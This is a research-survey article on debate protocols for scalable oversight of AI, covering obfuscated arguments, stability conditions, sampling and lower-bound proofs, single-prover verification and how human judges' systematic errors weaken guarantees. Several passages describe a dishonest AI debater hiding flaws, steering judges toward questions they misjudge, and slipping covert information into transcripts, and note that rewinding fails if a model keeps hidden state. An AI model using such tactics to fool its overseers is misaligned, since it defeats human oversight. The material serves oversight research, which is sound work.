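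Honest Alice needs a stable argument because Bob can otherwise spread a large lie across many sub-claims. Suppose all ten sub-claims are true, but Bob calls the conclusion false and again says that exactly one of the ten is wrong. His estimate for each sub-claim is off by only 0.1, so Alice gains only 0.1 points for exposing a completely false estimate of the conclusion. With a thousand sub-claims, she would gain 0.001. Alice averages zero when her argument is obfuscated, and telling the two cases apart would take an enormous number of debates. The protocol therefore rejects very unstable arguments even when they are correct.

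### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem proves completeness and soundness for questions drawn from a given distribution. For completeness, if Alice can answer every sub-claim and her argument is ρ-stable, honest play gives her an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does. For soundness, whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her average payoff to 1/ρ^(*d*+1) times her rate of correct answers, plus a small error that shrinks as Bob gets more computing power. With ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest Alice gets at least 1/256 on average, while an Alice who is right half the time can be held to little more than 1/512.

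In every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice leading, she therefore answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε. To guarantee 95 per cent accuracy with ρ = 4 and three levels, Alice must have stable arguments on all but about one question in 25,600 and be able to answer the sub-claims equally often. The guarantee is average-case, so it does not identify which questions she gets wrong.

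The winning Bob depends on the Alice he faces because the proof constructs him in response to her. It starts with a Bob who gives every combination of answers the same probability, and it corrects his probabilities whenever Alice could tell them from the truth. After a limited number of corrections, she no longer can. But each correction uses the true answers, so nobody could carry out the construction in practice. The theorem shows that a Bob of limited size exists, but training would have to find him some other way.

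The bound on Bob's size also contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims at each step. This factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99, so the protocol suits arguments with few sub-claims at each step. Bob must also be able to use whatever Alice knows. In another comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Irving wrote that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob has no defence against.

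Stability matters only for completeness. If Alice has no stable argument, Bob can still keep her from profiting from a false one, and her average payoff falls below a known threshold, so the developers can see this and treat the training as unsuccessful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore regard stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. The drawback is that some questions go unanswered even though both debaters know the answer. Mathematical proofs are an obvious case because every step must be right. The researchers suggest having a computer check those in Lean and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

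Barnes admired the formal work but wrote that it should not be "a substantial update" about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always seen them as a threat to completeness. A protocol can become sound by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but it then discards honest arguments of the same form. She also said the new protocol does not solve the examples in her original account. Irving agreed with her overall assessment.

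How often a true answer has a stable argument is still an open question. Barnes thought the honest players in her experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. As a counterexample, she described a model that learns to translate between two languages without any paired examples. It may translate a sentence correctly but have no compact, stable argument for its choice. Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute suggested testing this with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters see the proof but the judge does not. A dishonest debater could offer a different valid proof, so the honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural. Pfau was unsure what independent evidence would look like in that case.

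Barnes hoped for a protocol that could recognise when the debaters would be able to locate any flaw in an argument, and could accept long and unstable arguments in those cases. Prover-estimator debate does not do this.

### Sampling the argument

The first version of the prover-estimator paper had an error in its main theorem. The paper defined stability using the probability of each sub-claim given the answers to others, while the corrected definition uses each sub-claim's probability on its own. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error and became co-authors of the revised version of July 2026. The corrected condition is equivalent to a limit on fractional block sensitivity, a quantity that theorists already used to study how many questions a randomised checker must ask. The three also worked with Brown-Cohen to design a simpler protocol based on this limit.

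Li and colleagues assume everyone has agreed in advance on a rule for combining sub-claims, such as majority vote. The debate then goes as follows.

1. Alice answers the main question.
2. She splits it into *q* sub-claims and says whether each is true. If the agreed rule, applied to these answers, does not give her main answer, she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity exceeds a set limit ρ, she loses.
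4. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and Alice must defend her answer to it in the same way.
5. After *d* levels, the judge answers the remaining sub-claim. Alice wins if her answer matches.

To calculate the fractional block sensitivity, Bob considers every set of sub-claims that would overturn the conclusion if Alice were wrong about all of them. He gives each of these overturning sets B a weight *w*(B) of at least 0, so that for every sub-claim, the weights of the sets containing it add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight, Σ *w*(B), that he can assign this way.

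In the dual problem, Bob gives each sub-claim *i* a weight *t*(*i*) of at least 0. He makes the total Σ *t*(*i*) as small as possible while keeping the combined weight of every overturning set at 1 or more. The two problems have the same optimum, by a standard theorem of linear programming.

Suppose Alice says that three sub-claims are all true, and the majority of them decides the conclusion. Any two errors overturn it. In the first problem, each of the three pairs can have weight 1/2, because each sub-claim belongs to two pairs. In the dual, each sub-claim gets weight 1/2, so every pair weighs 1. Both totals are 1.5.

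Bob also uses the dual weights to sample, picking each sub-claim with probability *t*(*i*) divided by the total weight. In the example, each sub-claim has a one-in-three chance of being picked. If Alice's conclusion is false, at least two of her three answers are wrong, so Bob picks a wrong one with probability at least 2/3, which is 1/1.5.

The general proof follows the same reasoning. Suppose Alice's current answer is false, and let B be the set of sub-claims she has answered wrongly. B cannot be empty, because correct sub-answers would have led to the correct conclusion. Reversing her answers in B would make all her sub-answers correct and change the conclusion, so B is an overturning set and has a total weight of at least 1. Alice passed the sensitivity check, so the weights of all the sub-claims sum to at most ρ. Bob therefore picks a sub-claim in B with probability at least 1/ρ, and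 Alice must then defend another false answer one level down. Over *d* levels, the probability that she has already lost or is still defending a false answer when the judge rules is at least ρ^(−*d*).

The debate over eight numbers, in which Bob flips coins, is a small example of this result. Each of Alice's claims was true only if both halves were right, so ρ was 2. Over three levels the bound is 1/8, which is exactly Bob's chance of reaching 91.

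Bob no longer has to know or guess where the flaw is, so Alice gains nothing by hiding it. He only has to do a calculation and make a random draw, which an ordinary program could do, at least for simple rules such as majority vote. The protocol is in effect a random audit of Alice's argument. It is sound on every question, however much more capable Alice is than Bob. Honesty is a dominant strategy for Alice if she knows a suitable way to split the question and can answer each sub-claim.

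A useful guarantee needs both a low ρ and few levels, so the sensitivity limit alone would not stop the factoring trick. If Alice claims that none of a thousand intervals contains a factor, ρ is 1,000 and she fails the check. She can lower ρ to 2 by repeatedly halving the range instead, but isolating a factor of RSA-2048, which has 2,048 binary digits, then takes about 2,000 levels, and the bound becomes negligible.

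### Ninety-nine sub-claims

In Li and colleagues' example, a social-science study makes a statistical assumption, and the agreed rule is to accept it if most correct papers in the field support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 are correct and support the assumption. A majority is 50, so if the conclusion is false, at least 17 of her 66 papers fail to support it. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 and the others none. The total is 66/17, or 3.88, which Li and colleagues round to 4 in their general calculation for a two-thirds majority. Bob catches one of the papers that fail to support the assumption about once in four tries.

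If Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single error overturns the majority, and ρ is 50. If the conclusion needs all 99 sub-claims to be true, ρ is 99. The differences multiply when each sub-claim splits the same way over three levels.

| Alice's argument at each level | ρ | ρ³ | Debates for a 99 per cent chance of catching a false answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 66 of 99 true, majority decides | about 4 | 64 | 293 |
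| 50 of 99 true, majority decides | 50 | 125,000 | about 576,000 |
| 99 of 99 true, all needed | 99 | 970,299 | about 4.5 million |

The whole argument has 99³ = 970,299 leaf questions. For the two-thirds majority, the judge makes only 293 judgements, one per debate. Where every sub-claim is needed, the judge would do better to answer every leaf question once than to judge the debates. Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol with only black-box access to the judge needs at least on the order of ρ^*d* queries.

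The 2023 protocol would need only one human judgement for the same argument, but Alice would have to write out all 970,299 leaves. Here she answers 297 sub-claims in each debate, or about 87,000 over the 293 debates.

A single debate is still a weak signal, since Alice may win with a false answer up to 63 times out of 64. There are also true answers that she cannot defend. With the limit set at 4, an honest Alice needs at least 66 of the 99 papers on one side, so she cannot defend either conclusion if between 34 and 65 papers support the assumption. The new protocol covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, so Barnes's objection about completeness applies to it as well. An argument that needs two sub-claims at each step can pass, because ρ is only 2, but the work it requires doubles with every level.

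### When the evidence shares an error

The example counts 66 papers as 66 separate votes, although papers in one field often use the same data or methods. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, discuss this problem for AI systems that do safety research. Their results share assumptions and methods, the systems share weights and training data, and their human reviewers share biases. If reviewers misjudge these connections, their overall assessment can be badly wrong even when no individual result is. Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, write that debate may not work here because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

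The theorems do not assume independence. Suppose a conclusion rests on the majority of three studies, each with a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. If all three rely on the same dataset and fail together, it is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Stability with ρ = 1.5 guarantees only that the figure is at most 15 per cent, however the errors are related. For 66 supporting papers out of 99, each with the same chance of error, the guaranteed limit is 39 per cent, though a person who assumed independence would be far more confident in the conclusion.

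Bob's sampling catches a shared error only if the judge can see the error in a single paper. Suppose all 66 papers used the same faulty questionnaire. If the judge would notice the fault in any of them, Bob catches Alice whichever paper he picks. But if the fault is visible only when someone compares the papers, the judge approves each one and Alice wins every debate. The proof is still valid in that case, because it defines the correct answer as the result of applying the agreed rule to the judge's answers.

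Alice could make the shared assumption a sub-claim of its own, so that the conclusion requires a sound questionnaire as well as a majority of papers. This adds little work, since the sensitivity rises only from 3.88 to 4.88 and Bob checks the questionnaire in about one debate out of five. But someone has to know that the papers share the assumption. The protocol lets Bob object that Alice's conclusion is too sensitive to the sub-claims she has listed, but not that she has left one out.

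The people who approve the rule for combining sub-claims must make that judgement. Li and colleagues require that people can easily verify that such a rule gives the right answer. Brown-Cohen and Irving had already asked whether a human judge could accurately say whether three pieces of evidence are independent. Bowkis and colleagues count combining correlated evidence among the tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

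## Proofs of what no debate protocol can do

In the sampling protocol, the number of debates needed to catch a false answer grows as ρ^*d*. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats the judge as a black box can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

### The lower bound

The proof makes the checker's task as easy as possible. Bob is honest and works with the judge, so the two count as a single checker. The checker sees Alice's whole tree of claims at once, whereas a debate follows only one path. It can talk to Alice for any length of time, make random choices, and choose each leaf question based on earlier answers. The only limit is *m*, the number of questions it can ask the human oracle.

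The proof compares two possible judges. Alice's main claim is true under the first judge's answers. The second judge answers a small set of leaf questions differently, just enough to make the claim false, and the checker rarely asks any of these questions. Alice argues the same way in both cases, so the checker cannot tell the judges apart until it asks a question from that set.

In the example with 66 supporting papers out of 99, the second judge rejects 17 of the 66, just enough to overturn the majority. A checker that asks about one of the 66 at random hits a rejected paper with probability 17/66, or 1/ρ. If the checker is more likely to pick some papers than others, the second judge can reject the 17 it is least likely to pick, so the probability is no higher. The general proof uses the weights that define fractional block sensitivity to show that, for every checker, some set of changed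 judgments overturns the result but is hit with probability at most 1/ρ.

The argument repeats at each level. Over three levels, the second judge disagrees with the first on 17³ = 4,913 of the 970,299 leaf questions, and a checker who asks one question finds a disagreement with probability at most 1/ρ³. Over *d* levels, a checker who asks *m* questions finds one with probability at most *m*/ρ^*d*, so replacing one judge with the other changes the checker's chance of accepting the claim by at most that amount.

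A checker that errs with probability at most δ must accept with probability at least 1 − δ in the first case and at most δ in the second, so it needs *m* ≥ (1 − 2δ)ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4, three levels (*d* = 3) and an error rate of δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.8 × 64 = 51.2, so the checker needs at least 52 questions. The sampling protocol reaches the same error rate with 147 debates, each ending in one question.

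| Alice's argument at each of three levels | ρ | Fewest questions for any checker | Questions in the sampling protocol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 66 of 99 true, majority decides | about 4 | 52 | 147 |
| 50 of 99 true, majority decides | 50 | 100,000 | about 288,000 |
| 99 of 99 true, all needed | 99 | 776,240 | about 2.2 million |

With the exact value of ρ, 3.88, the first minimum is 47. In the last row, asking every leaf question once takes 970,299 questions, so no black-box method can ask far fewer questions than brute force.

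Li and colleagues call their protocol instance-optimal because the bound applies to each argument separately, not only to the hardest ones. The protocol matches the bound for a fixed error rate. If the checker may err only 1 per cent of the time, the minimum rises to 63 questions, but the protocol needs 293.

### What the bound leaves out

The bound of 52 is a minimum for the total number of questions that Bob and the judge ask. Bob's questions are predictions and may take no human time, which is how the 2023 protocol can settle the same argument with one human answer.

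In the debate over eight numbers, with ρ = 2 and three levels, the formula requires seven questions for a 10 per cent error rate. But if Bob already knows that 91 is not prime, the judge needs to answer only one. In the model, Bob can know this only by asking the oracle.

The proof also assumes that all the leaf questions are different. If 99 sub-claims reduced to the same question, one answer would settle them all. The proof also fixes the tree, so the bound applies to checking a given argument. Another argument for the same claim, with a lower ρ or fewer levels, might need far fewer questions.

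Finally, the second judge may differ from the first on any set of questions and agree on everything else. Real people are more predictable, since someone who rejects one paper because of its questionnaire will probably reject others that use it. A checker with information about such patterns could do better, but a black box provides none.

### Opening the black box

A proof that opens the black box can use the inner workings of whatever answers the questions. The classic example is IP = PSPACE (IP stands for interactive proof), the theorem that a single untrusted prover can convince a fast verifier of any true PSPACE statement.

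A small counting problem shows the main idea. Suppose *x* and *y* can each be 0 or 1, and Alice claims that all four combinations satisfy "*x* or *y*", but only three do. The verifier rewrites the condition as *x* + *y* − *xy*, which equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not. This expression also has a value when *x* is another number, such as 7, where the original condition is undefined.

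The verifier asks Alice to add up the expression over both values of *y* and give the result as a function of *x*. The correct result is *x* + 1, which equals 1 and 2 at the two permitted values of *x*, for a total of three. To defend a total of four, Alice must give a different function, such as the constant 2. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so if the verifier picks *x* at random from a million numbers, Alice's function is almost certainly wrong there. At *x* = 7, for example, her function gives 2 and the correct value is 8. The verifier treats *y* the same way and finally evaluates *x* + *y* − *xy* directly. With a hundred variables, this takes a hundred rounds instead of 10³⁰ checks.

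The method fails if the condition includes a human judgement, such as whether paper *x* is sound. If there are only two papers, numbered 0 and 1, the verifier cannot ask anyone about paper 7. If a judge made up answers, they would be very unlikely to fit a single polynomial.

A result relativises if it stays true when all the parties can consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, but the 2018 theorem about debate does. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, cite the view of researchers at the UK AI Security Institute that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

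Li and colleagues think it implausible that the classical methods will apply to human judgement, because one would essentially have to "read the code" that implements human judgement. A model trained to predict human verdicts does have code, but a proof based on that code would apply only to the model's verdicts. Li and colleagues leave open whether a weaker assumption about the judge could lead to better protocols.

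### Proofs with only one debater

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) remove the second debater. Debate requires two AI systems with equal abilities and the right incentives to oppose each other, and one of them must be truthful. Chen and colleagues doubt that these conditions are realistic. In their protocols, a single AI system must convince a verifier that can query the human oracle a few times.

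No such protocol can work for every computation. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that short proofs are impossible for computations that query a random oracle, even if the prover and verifier can interact and the prover's computing power is limited. Intuitively, as in the argument with 99 necessary sub-claims, the verifier has to check every oracle answer if one wrong answer can change the result.

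Chen and colleagues therefore add assumptions. The first is that the computation is ε-robust, meaning its output stays the same even if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong.

1. The prover carries out the computation, records every question and answer, and sends the verifier a hash of the record. This is a short fingerprint that makes it infeasible to change the record later.
2. The prover shows, by a standard cryptographic method, that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output.
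3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, the prover reveals them, and the verifier checks each one with the oracle.

If the output is false, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be wrong. The verifier misses all of them with probability at most 1/e², or about 13.5 per cent. For a contract that takes 10,000 human judgements and tolerates errors in 1 per cent of them, the verifier asks 200 questions.

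Alternatively, one can assume that the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree. The verifier then needs to ask only one question, at a random point, because two different low-degree polynomials agree at few points, just as two different lines meet at most once. A database can meet this condition, because one can calculate a suitable polynomial from its entries. A human judge cannot, because the random point may not correspond to a real question. For example, it may require an assessment of paper number 7 when there are only two papers.

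Guan and colleagues improve the first kind of protocol by rewinding the prover. The verifier saves the model's state, asks a question, then restores the saved state and asks another, so the model cannot base its answers on earlier questions. Barnes's cross-examination of saved copies relies on the same idea. In this protocol, rewinding replaces the cryptography, but the guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier does not reset.

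| Protocol | Assumption | Computing power of a cheating prover | Questions to the oracle, roughly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues, questions independent of earlier answers | ε-robust computation | unlimited | 1/ε |
| Chen and colleagues, questions in *d* dependent levels | ε-robust computation | unlimited | *d*/ε |
| Chen and colleagues, with cryptography | ε-robust computation | polynomial time | 1/ε |
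| Chen and colleagues, low-degree oracle | polynomial answers | polynomial time | 1 |
| Guan and colleagues | ε-robust on the given input, prover rewindable | unlimited | 1/ε |

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol with an image classifier in place of the human. The classifier identified handwritten digits from six visible pixels, and the largest computation consulted it about 67 million times. The verifier needed a median of about 76 questions to reduce the chance of accepting a false output to 2⁻⁴⁰. With simple random sampling, 76 questions are enough only if a false output requires about 30 per cent of the answers to be wrong, so the test computations were probably very tolerant of errors. The verifier was faster than direct evaluation only when the computation consulted the classifier more than about seven million times.

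Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement, since people make mistakes and a result that depends on a few of their answers means little. They suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer from several people. This corrects occasional slips but not systematic errors. They leave open which realistic tasks are robust enough.

Their definition requires robustness on every input, which rules out a plain majority vote because some votes split 50 to 49. Guan and colleagues require robustness only on the input at hand, so their protocol can handle the three-level argument with 66 of 99 papers. A false result in that argument may involve only 4,913 wrong answers out of 970,299. Uniform sampling finds one of them about once in 198 tries, while Bob's weighted sampling finds one about once in 59.

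The single prover also has to work through the entire computation, while Alice answers only the sub-claims along one path. The verifier needs a full description of the computation at the start. Chen and colleagues ask whether the verifier could do without that description, because people may want to train AI systems on tasks that nobody can write a procedure for.

### Two worlds the judge cannot tell apart

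All these protocols aim to determine what result the judge's answers lead to while asking the judge few questions. None can itself establish that this result is true. The following derivation is not from the papers above and needs only the definition of a zero-sum game.

Suppose Alice defends the answer "yes", which is true in one possible world and false in another. Suppose also that, for any given transcript, the judge is equally likely to rule for her in both worlds.

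1. Any pair of strategies produces the same transcripts in both worlds, and therefore the same payoffs.
2. The value of the game, which is Alice's chance of winning when both sides play optimally, depends only on the payoffs. It is therefore the same number *v* in both worlds.
3. Completeness requires *v* to be more than one half in the world where "yes" is true. Soundness requires it to be less than one half in the world where "yes" is false. No number meets both requirements, so the protocol fails in at least one of the worlds.

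Even debaters who know which world they are in cannot help the judge tell the two apart. Suppose a questionnaire used in 66 papers is sound in one world and faulty in the other, and no explanation can make the judge recognise the fault. In the second world, Bob can truthfully say that the questionnaire is faulty, but the judge has no more reason to believe him than if he said so falsely in the first. Training therefore rewards the same behaviour in both worlds.

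A slight difference in the judge's reactions may not be enough. If the judge's chance of ruling for Alice differs between the two games by at most five percentage points on every transcript, the values of the games also differ by at most five points. That is less than the 20-point gap guaranteed by the 2023 protocol for a judge whose answers vary.

The soundness theorems still hold because M(H), the correct result by their definition, is also the same in both worlds. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the single-prover proofs and the work on debate both use this standard of correctness.

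The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a similar pair of worlds. In one world a diamond is safe, and in the other it is gone, but someone has hacked the camera so that the picture looks the same. If an AI system answers as a human viewer would, it gives the same answers in both. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues more generally that an evaluator cannot certify some things, whatever the gap in ability. Its formal result concerns distinctions that a judge cannot draw unaided, and does not model debate. The derivation above covers only distinctions that the judge still cannot draw after hearing the best arguments from both sides.

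One way around this limit is evidence that differs between the two worlds and changes how the judge reacts. In the software debate, the judge looks up which version of a library the live system runs. The result differs between the worlds, so the same transcript can lead to different verdicts. ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes facts, such as tampering with a camera, that would change people's evaluation if they learned them. A debater can point out such a fact, but could say "someone hacked the camera" in either world. The judge therefore needs evidence beyond the debater's claim, such as a report from a guard who has opened the vault.

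Evidence that is hard to forge can have the same effect. The derivation assumes that the debaters can produce the same transcripts in both worlds. If a laboratory digitally signed its data in only one world, Alice can show a valid signature only in that world.

The remaining possibility is an outside check on the judge, such as comparing the judge's answers with known answers to similar questions. This does not help the debate distinguish the two worlds, but it can show how far to trust the verdict. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives an example in which a person rates four blocks of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. The ratings fit a preference for vulnerabilities as well as they fit the person's true preferences. Adding a fifth block resolves the ambiguity if one knows how the person forms beliefs about code, but that knowledge must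 come from a source other than the ratings.

Many of the questions debate is meant for have no known answers to compare with. A commenter raised this problem under Irving's UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) essay on systematic errors. One reply suggested that larger teams with more expertise and time could sometimes supply better answers to check against. Such checks would reveal mistakes those teams avoid, but not those they share with the judge.

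## Proofs that allow for mistakes by the judge

The harm done by human judges' mistakes depends on whether different people make the same ones. Suppose a judge is right about 70 per cent of questions. If seven people in ten give the right answer to every question, the majority of eleven people is right about 92 per cent of the time, and the majority of 101 people more than 99.99 per cent of the time. If instead everybody is right about the same seven questions in ten and wrong about the other three, the majority is right 70 per cent of the time, however many people vote.

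Random errors vary unpredictably from one answer to the next, while systematic errors recur with a certain kind of question. If most people get a question wrong, the error is systematic even if some people get it right. If 40 per cent of people know the answer, the majority of a group of eleven is right only 25 per cent of the time, so asking more people makes the result worse. Developers can tell there is a problem when raters make random errors, because the raters disagree, but raters who share a systematic error agree with each other and so look reliable.

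The 2023 protocol for a judge whose answers vary works only if repeated answers to one question are independent. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, build on that protocol and include this condition in their definition of the oracle. They also note that people may not fit the model, because the framing of true evidence can change how a person interprets it and influence later judgements. Alice has some room to do this, because the judge penalises only large misstatements of a probability, so she can misstate each one slightly without losing.

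Holland and colleagues calculate that the information she can convey this way about an unrelated matter may grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose a check for discrepancies that persist over several rounds. Their theorem measures the information in the transcript and doesn't show that it would sway anyone. If that information swayed the judge, the judge's errors would depend on what the debaters had said, and a fixed probability of error for each question would no longer describe them.

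For systematic error, which the 2023 protocol does not cover, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested two possible models. The judge could be wrong about a randomly selected set of questions, or about any set of limited size. The difference is large in the three-level argument in which 66 of 99 sub-claims are true at each step, assuming that false sub-claims have equally clear majorities against them. If the judge is always wrong about a random 20 per cent of the 970,299 leaf questions, fewer than 1 per cent of the lowest-level majorities change, and the final answer is practically certain to survive. If the errors can be anywhere, 4,913 of them, or half of one per cent of the leaf questions, can reverse the final answer. People's systematic errors are unlikely to be spread at random.

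### How sampling magnifies mistakes

A judge who is right about nearly every leaf question can still give the wrong verdict on a series of debates. The following calculation, which is not in any of the papers, adds an imperfect judge to the sampling protocol of Li and colleagues. In that protocol, a false answer loses each debate with probability at least 1/64 when ρ is 4 and there are three levels.

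Suppose the developers run 320 debates and reject Alice's answer if she loses even one. With a perfect judge, they accept a false answer with probability at most (63/64)³²⁰, or about 0.65 per cent. If the judge instead errs independently with probability 2 per cent on each leaf question, an honest Alice who defends a true leaf in every debate wins all 320 debates with probability 0.98³²⁰, or about 0.16 per cent. The developers then reject her correct answer more than 99 per cent of the time.

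| Judge's error rate on each leaf | Honest Alice's expected losses in 320 debates | Chance that she loses at least once | The same chance if seven people vote on each leaf |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 27% | below 0.01% |
| 0.5% | 1.6 | 80% | below 0.01% |
| 2% | 6.4 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 32 | above 99.99% | 58% |

Voting on each leaf solves the problem when errors are random and fairly rare, but it requires 2,240 human answers instead of 320. It does not correct systematic errors.

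The developers could also reject Alice only if she loses more than a certain number of debates. If the judge errs on exactly 2 per cent of leaves whatever the debaters do, an honest Alice loses 2 per cent of her debates and a lying Alice loses at least 3.5 per cent. About 2,500 debates are enough to tell them apart with a 1 per cent chance of error in either case.

But the debaters influence which leaf questions come up, so 2 per cent may be only the judge's highest error rate on any question. A dishonest Bob can then steer an honest Alice towards the questions judges most often get wrong, and she loses 2 per cent of the time. A lying Alice can choose sub-claims that judges almost never reject when they are true. She then loses only when Bob reaches a false leaf and the judge recognises it, which may happen in 0.98/64, or 1.53 per cent, of debates. The liar loses less often than the honest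 debater, so no threshold can separate them. A threshold works in this worst case only if the error rate η is less than (1 − η)/64, that is, below 1/65, or about 1.5 per cent.

With ρ = 4, the corresponding limit is 20 per cent for one level, 0.1 per cent for five levels and about one in a million for ten. Sampling requires such accuracy because Bob doesn't know where the flaw is and usually brings the judge a true leaf. If Bob knows that 91 is not prime in the debate over eight numbers, he can take the judge straight to it. The judge then only has to be right more than half the time about the leaf in dispute, because repetition can raise that accuracy as far as needed.

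The factor of 64 also limits how reliable M(H), the result of asking the judge every leaf question, can be. Under the stability condition of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the error rate can grow by a factor of ρ at each level, or 64 over three levels. A judge who errs on 0.1 per cent of leaves could therefore produce a wrong conclusion up to 6.4 per cent of the time. At 2 per cent, the bound exceeds 100 per cent and guarantees nothing. These are worst cases, in which the errors are concentrated where they do damage. Li and colleagues recommend being suspicious of any argument that is very sensitive to single pieces of evidence but relies on fuzzy human judgement at each step.

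Systematic errors can do less damage here than random ones if Alice can predict them. Suppose 70 of 99 papers support a conclusion, and every judge wrongly rejects the same two of them. Alice can concede those two, claim 68, and still have a clear majority, with ρ at about 3.6. Her answers match the judge's, so she never loses a debate. She reaches the right conclusion by making false statements about two papers. She could not do this if the errors were random, because she would not know which papers to concede.

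### A limited share of errors in unknown places

Conceding the judge's errors works only when the remaining evidence still supports the truth. In a 2025 essay on systematic errors, Irving looks for a protocol that protects against a judge whose errors favour a false conclusion. The essay starts with a procedure N whose result would be safe if the human oracle H made no errors, or perhaps only random ones. It then assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. Irving hopes that other methods can deal with errors on questions where H is known to be wrong.

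The new rule lets Bob reject some of the judge's answers. He chooses a classifier, R, that determines for every possible question whether he rejects the judge's answer. If the debate reaches a question where R rejects the answer, Bob may replace that answer with any other. R may reject the answers to at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion that relies on the judge's mistakes. Those mistakes make up at most a fraction ε of μ, so Bob can defeat her argument by choosing an R that covers exactly the questions the judge got wrong and substituting the correct answers. If no permitted R defeats her, an error-free judge would also have supported her conclusion.

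Bob can also replace correct answers with wrong ones, so Alice loses some debates in which her conclusion is true. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, then in equilibrium Alice can win if and only if she has an argument robust to an ε-fraction of errors. When Bob's changes would reverse the answer, the developers can treat the question as unsettled.

In the example with 66 supporting papers out of 99, suppose μ gives each paper equal weight. If ε is 5 per cent, Bob may overwrite four answers, which leaves Alice with 62 papers and a majority. If ε is 20 per cent, he may overwrite 19, which leaves her with 47, so she loses. In the three-level version of the argument, 4,913 overwritten answers are enough to defeat her, so Alice can win only if ε is below about 0.5 per cent.

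R must give an answer for every possible question, so Bob cannot write it out during a debate. Irving suggests using a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, as the classifier, much as in cross-examination.

1. The developers save Cliff after Bob has seen the main question and before the debate begins.
2. To find out whether Bob rejects the judge's answer to a question, they ask Cliff, and restore him to his saved state after each answer.
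3. They draw sample questions from μ and check that Cliff does not reject too many.
4. Alice and Bob then debate, both able to predict what Cliff would say. Bob may overwrite the judge's answer wherever Cliff rejects it.

Resetting Cliff keeps his choices consistent, and the sampling in the third step needs no human answers. But Cliff must work out before the debate starts which of the judge's answers to reject anywhere in it. Building Cliff up gradually as the debate descends might make this easier. However, different branches can lead to the same questions, so the permitted rejections cannot simply be divided among the branches, and Irving did not know how to build Cliff this way.

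Limits on computing power also weaken the result. If the debaters must be small circuits, Bob can reject only sets of questions that a small circuit can describe. The judge's mistakes might be too irregular for a small circuit to describe, in which case Bob could not correct them all. Irving's tentative intuition was that something meaningful would still hold.

### Which questions the error rate refers to

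The judge's error rate depends on the distribution of questions, μ, which could be either the natural distribution of questions people normally receive or the induced distribution of leaf questions that trained debaters bring to the judge. Suppose people always misread a certain kind of double negative, which occurs in one ordinary question out of a thousand. Their error rate on the natural distribution is 0.1 per cent. If a debater learns that these questions win debates, and they make up 60 per cent of the questions it brings to the judge, the error rate in debates is 60 per cent.

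A low error rate on ordinary questions is therefore not enough for safety. The induced distribution is easier to observe because developers can record which questions the trained debaters ask, whereas they may not know the natural distribution. In both cases, the bound ε remains an assumption, because developers can know the questions without knowing how many the judge gets wrong. Using the induced distribution also creates a loop, since the limit on Bob's rejections depends on which questions come up, and a new limit may lead the debaters to ask different questions after further training.

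ε is hard to measure because known answers are lacking, a problem a commenter pointed out under Irving's essay. Larger teams could supply some answers, but this helps only if developers know μ, which is also hard to determine. Another reply was that developers could set ε by how far they can raise it before the system stops making progress. Developers would then be choosing ε, which does not show that people's error rate is below it.

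A second objection is that Bob has too much power when μ covers many topics. The commenter replaced the human with an oracle that determines whether any given computer program eventually stops. Alice and Bob debate whether one particular program, T, stops. Bob can reject the answer to every question that bears on T, because such questions are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs. Alice then wins only if she can prove her answer without the oracle. The commenter assumed that Bob chooses what to reject after seeing the main question, which is the order in the version with Cliff.

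The same thing could happen with human judges. Suppose μ covers a million questions from every field, ε is 1 per cent, and a debate about caffeine depends on 99 papers. Bob may reject 10,000 answers, so he can overwrite all 99. If μ covers only the questions in the caffeine debate, he can't overwrite any of them, but this requires the much stronger assumption that people make almost no mistakes about caffeine research in particular. Systematic errors tend to cluster by topic, so an error rate that is right across all fields may be badly wrong for one. The essay and its discussion do not settle how broad μ should be.

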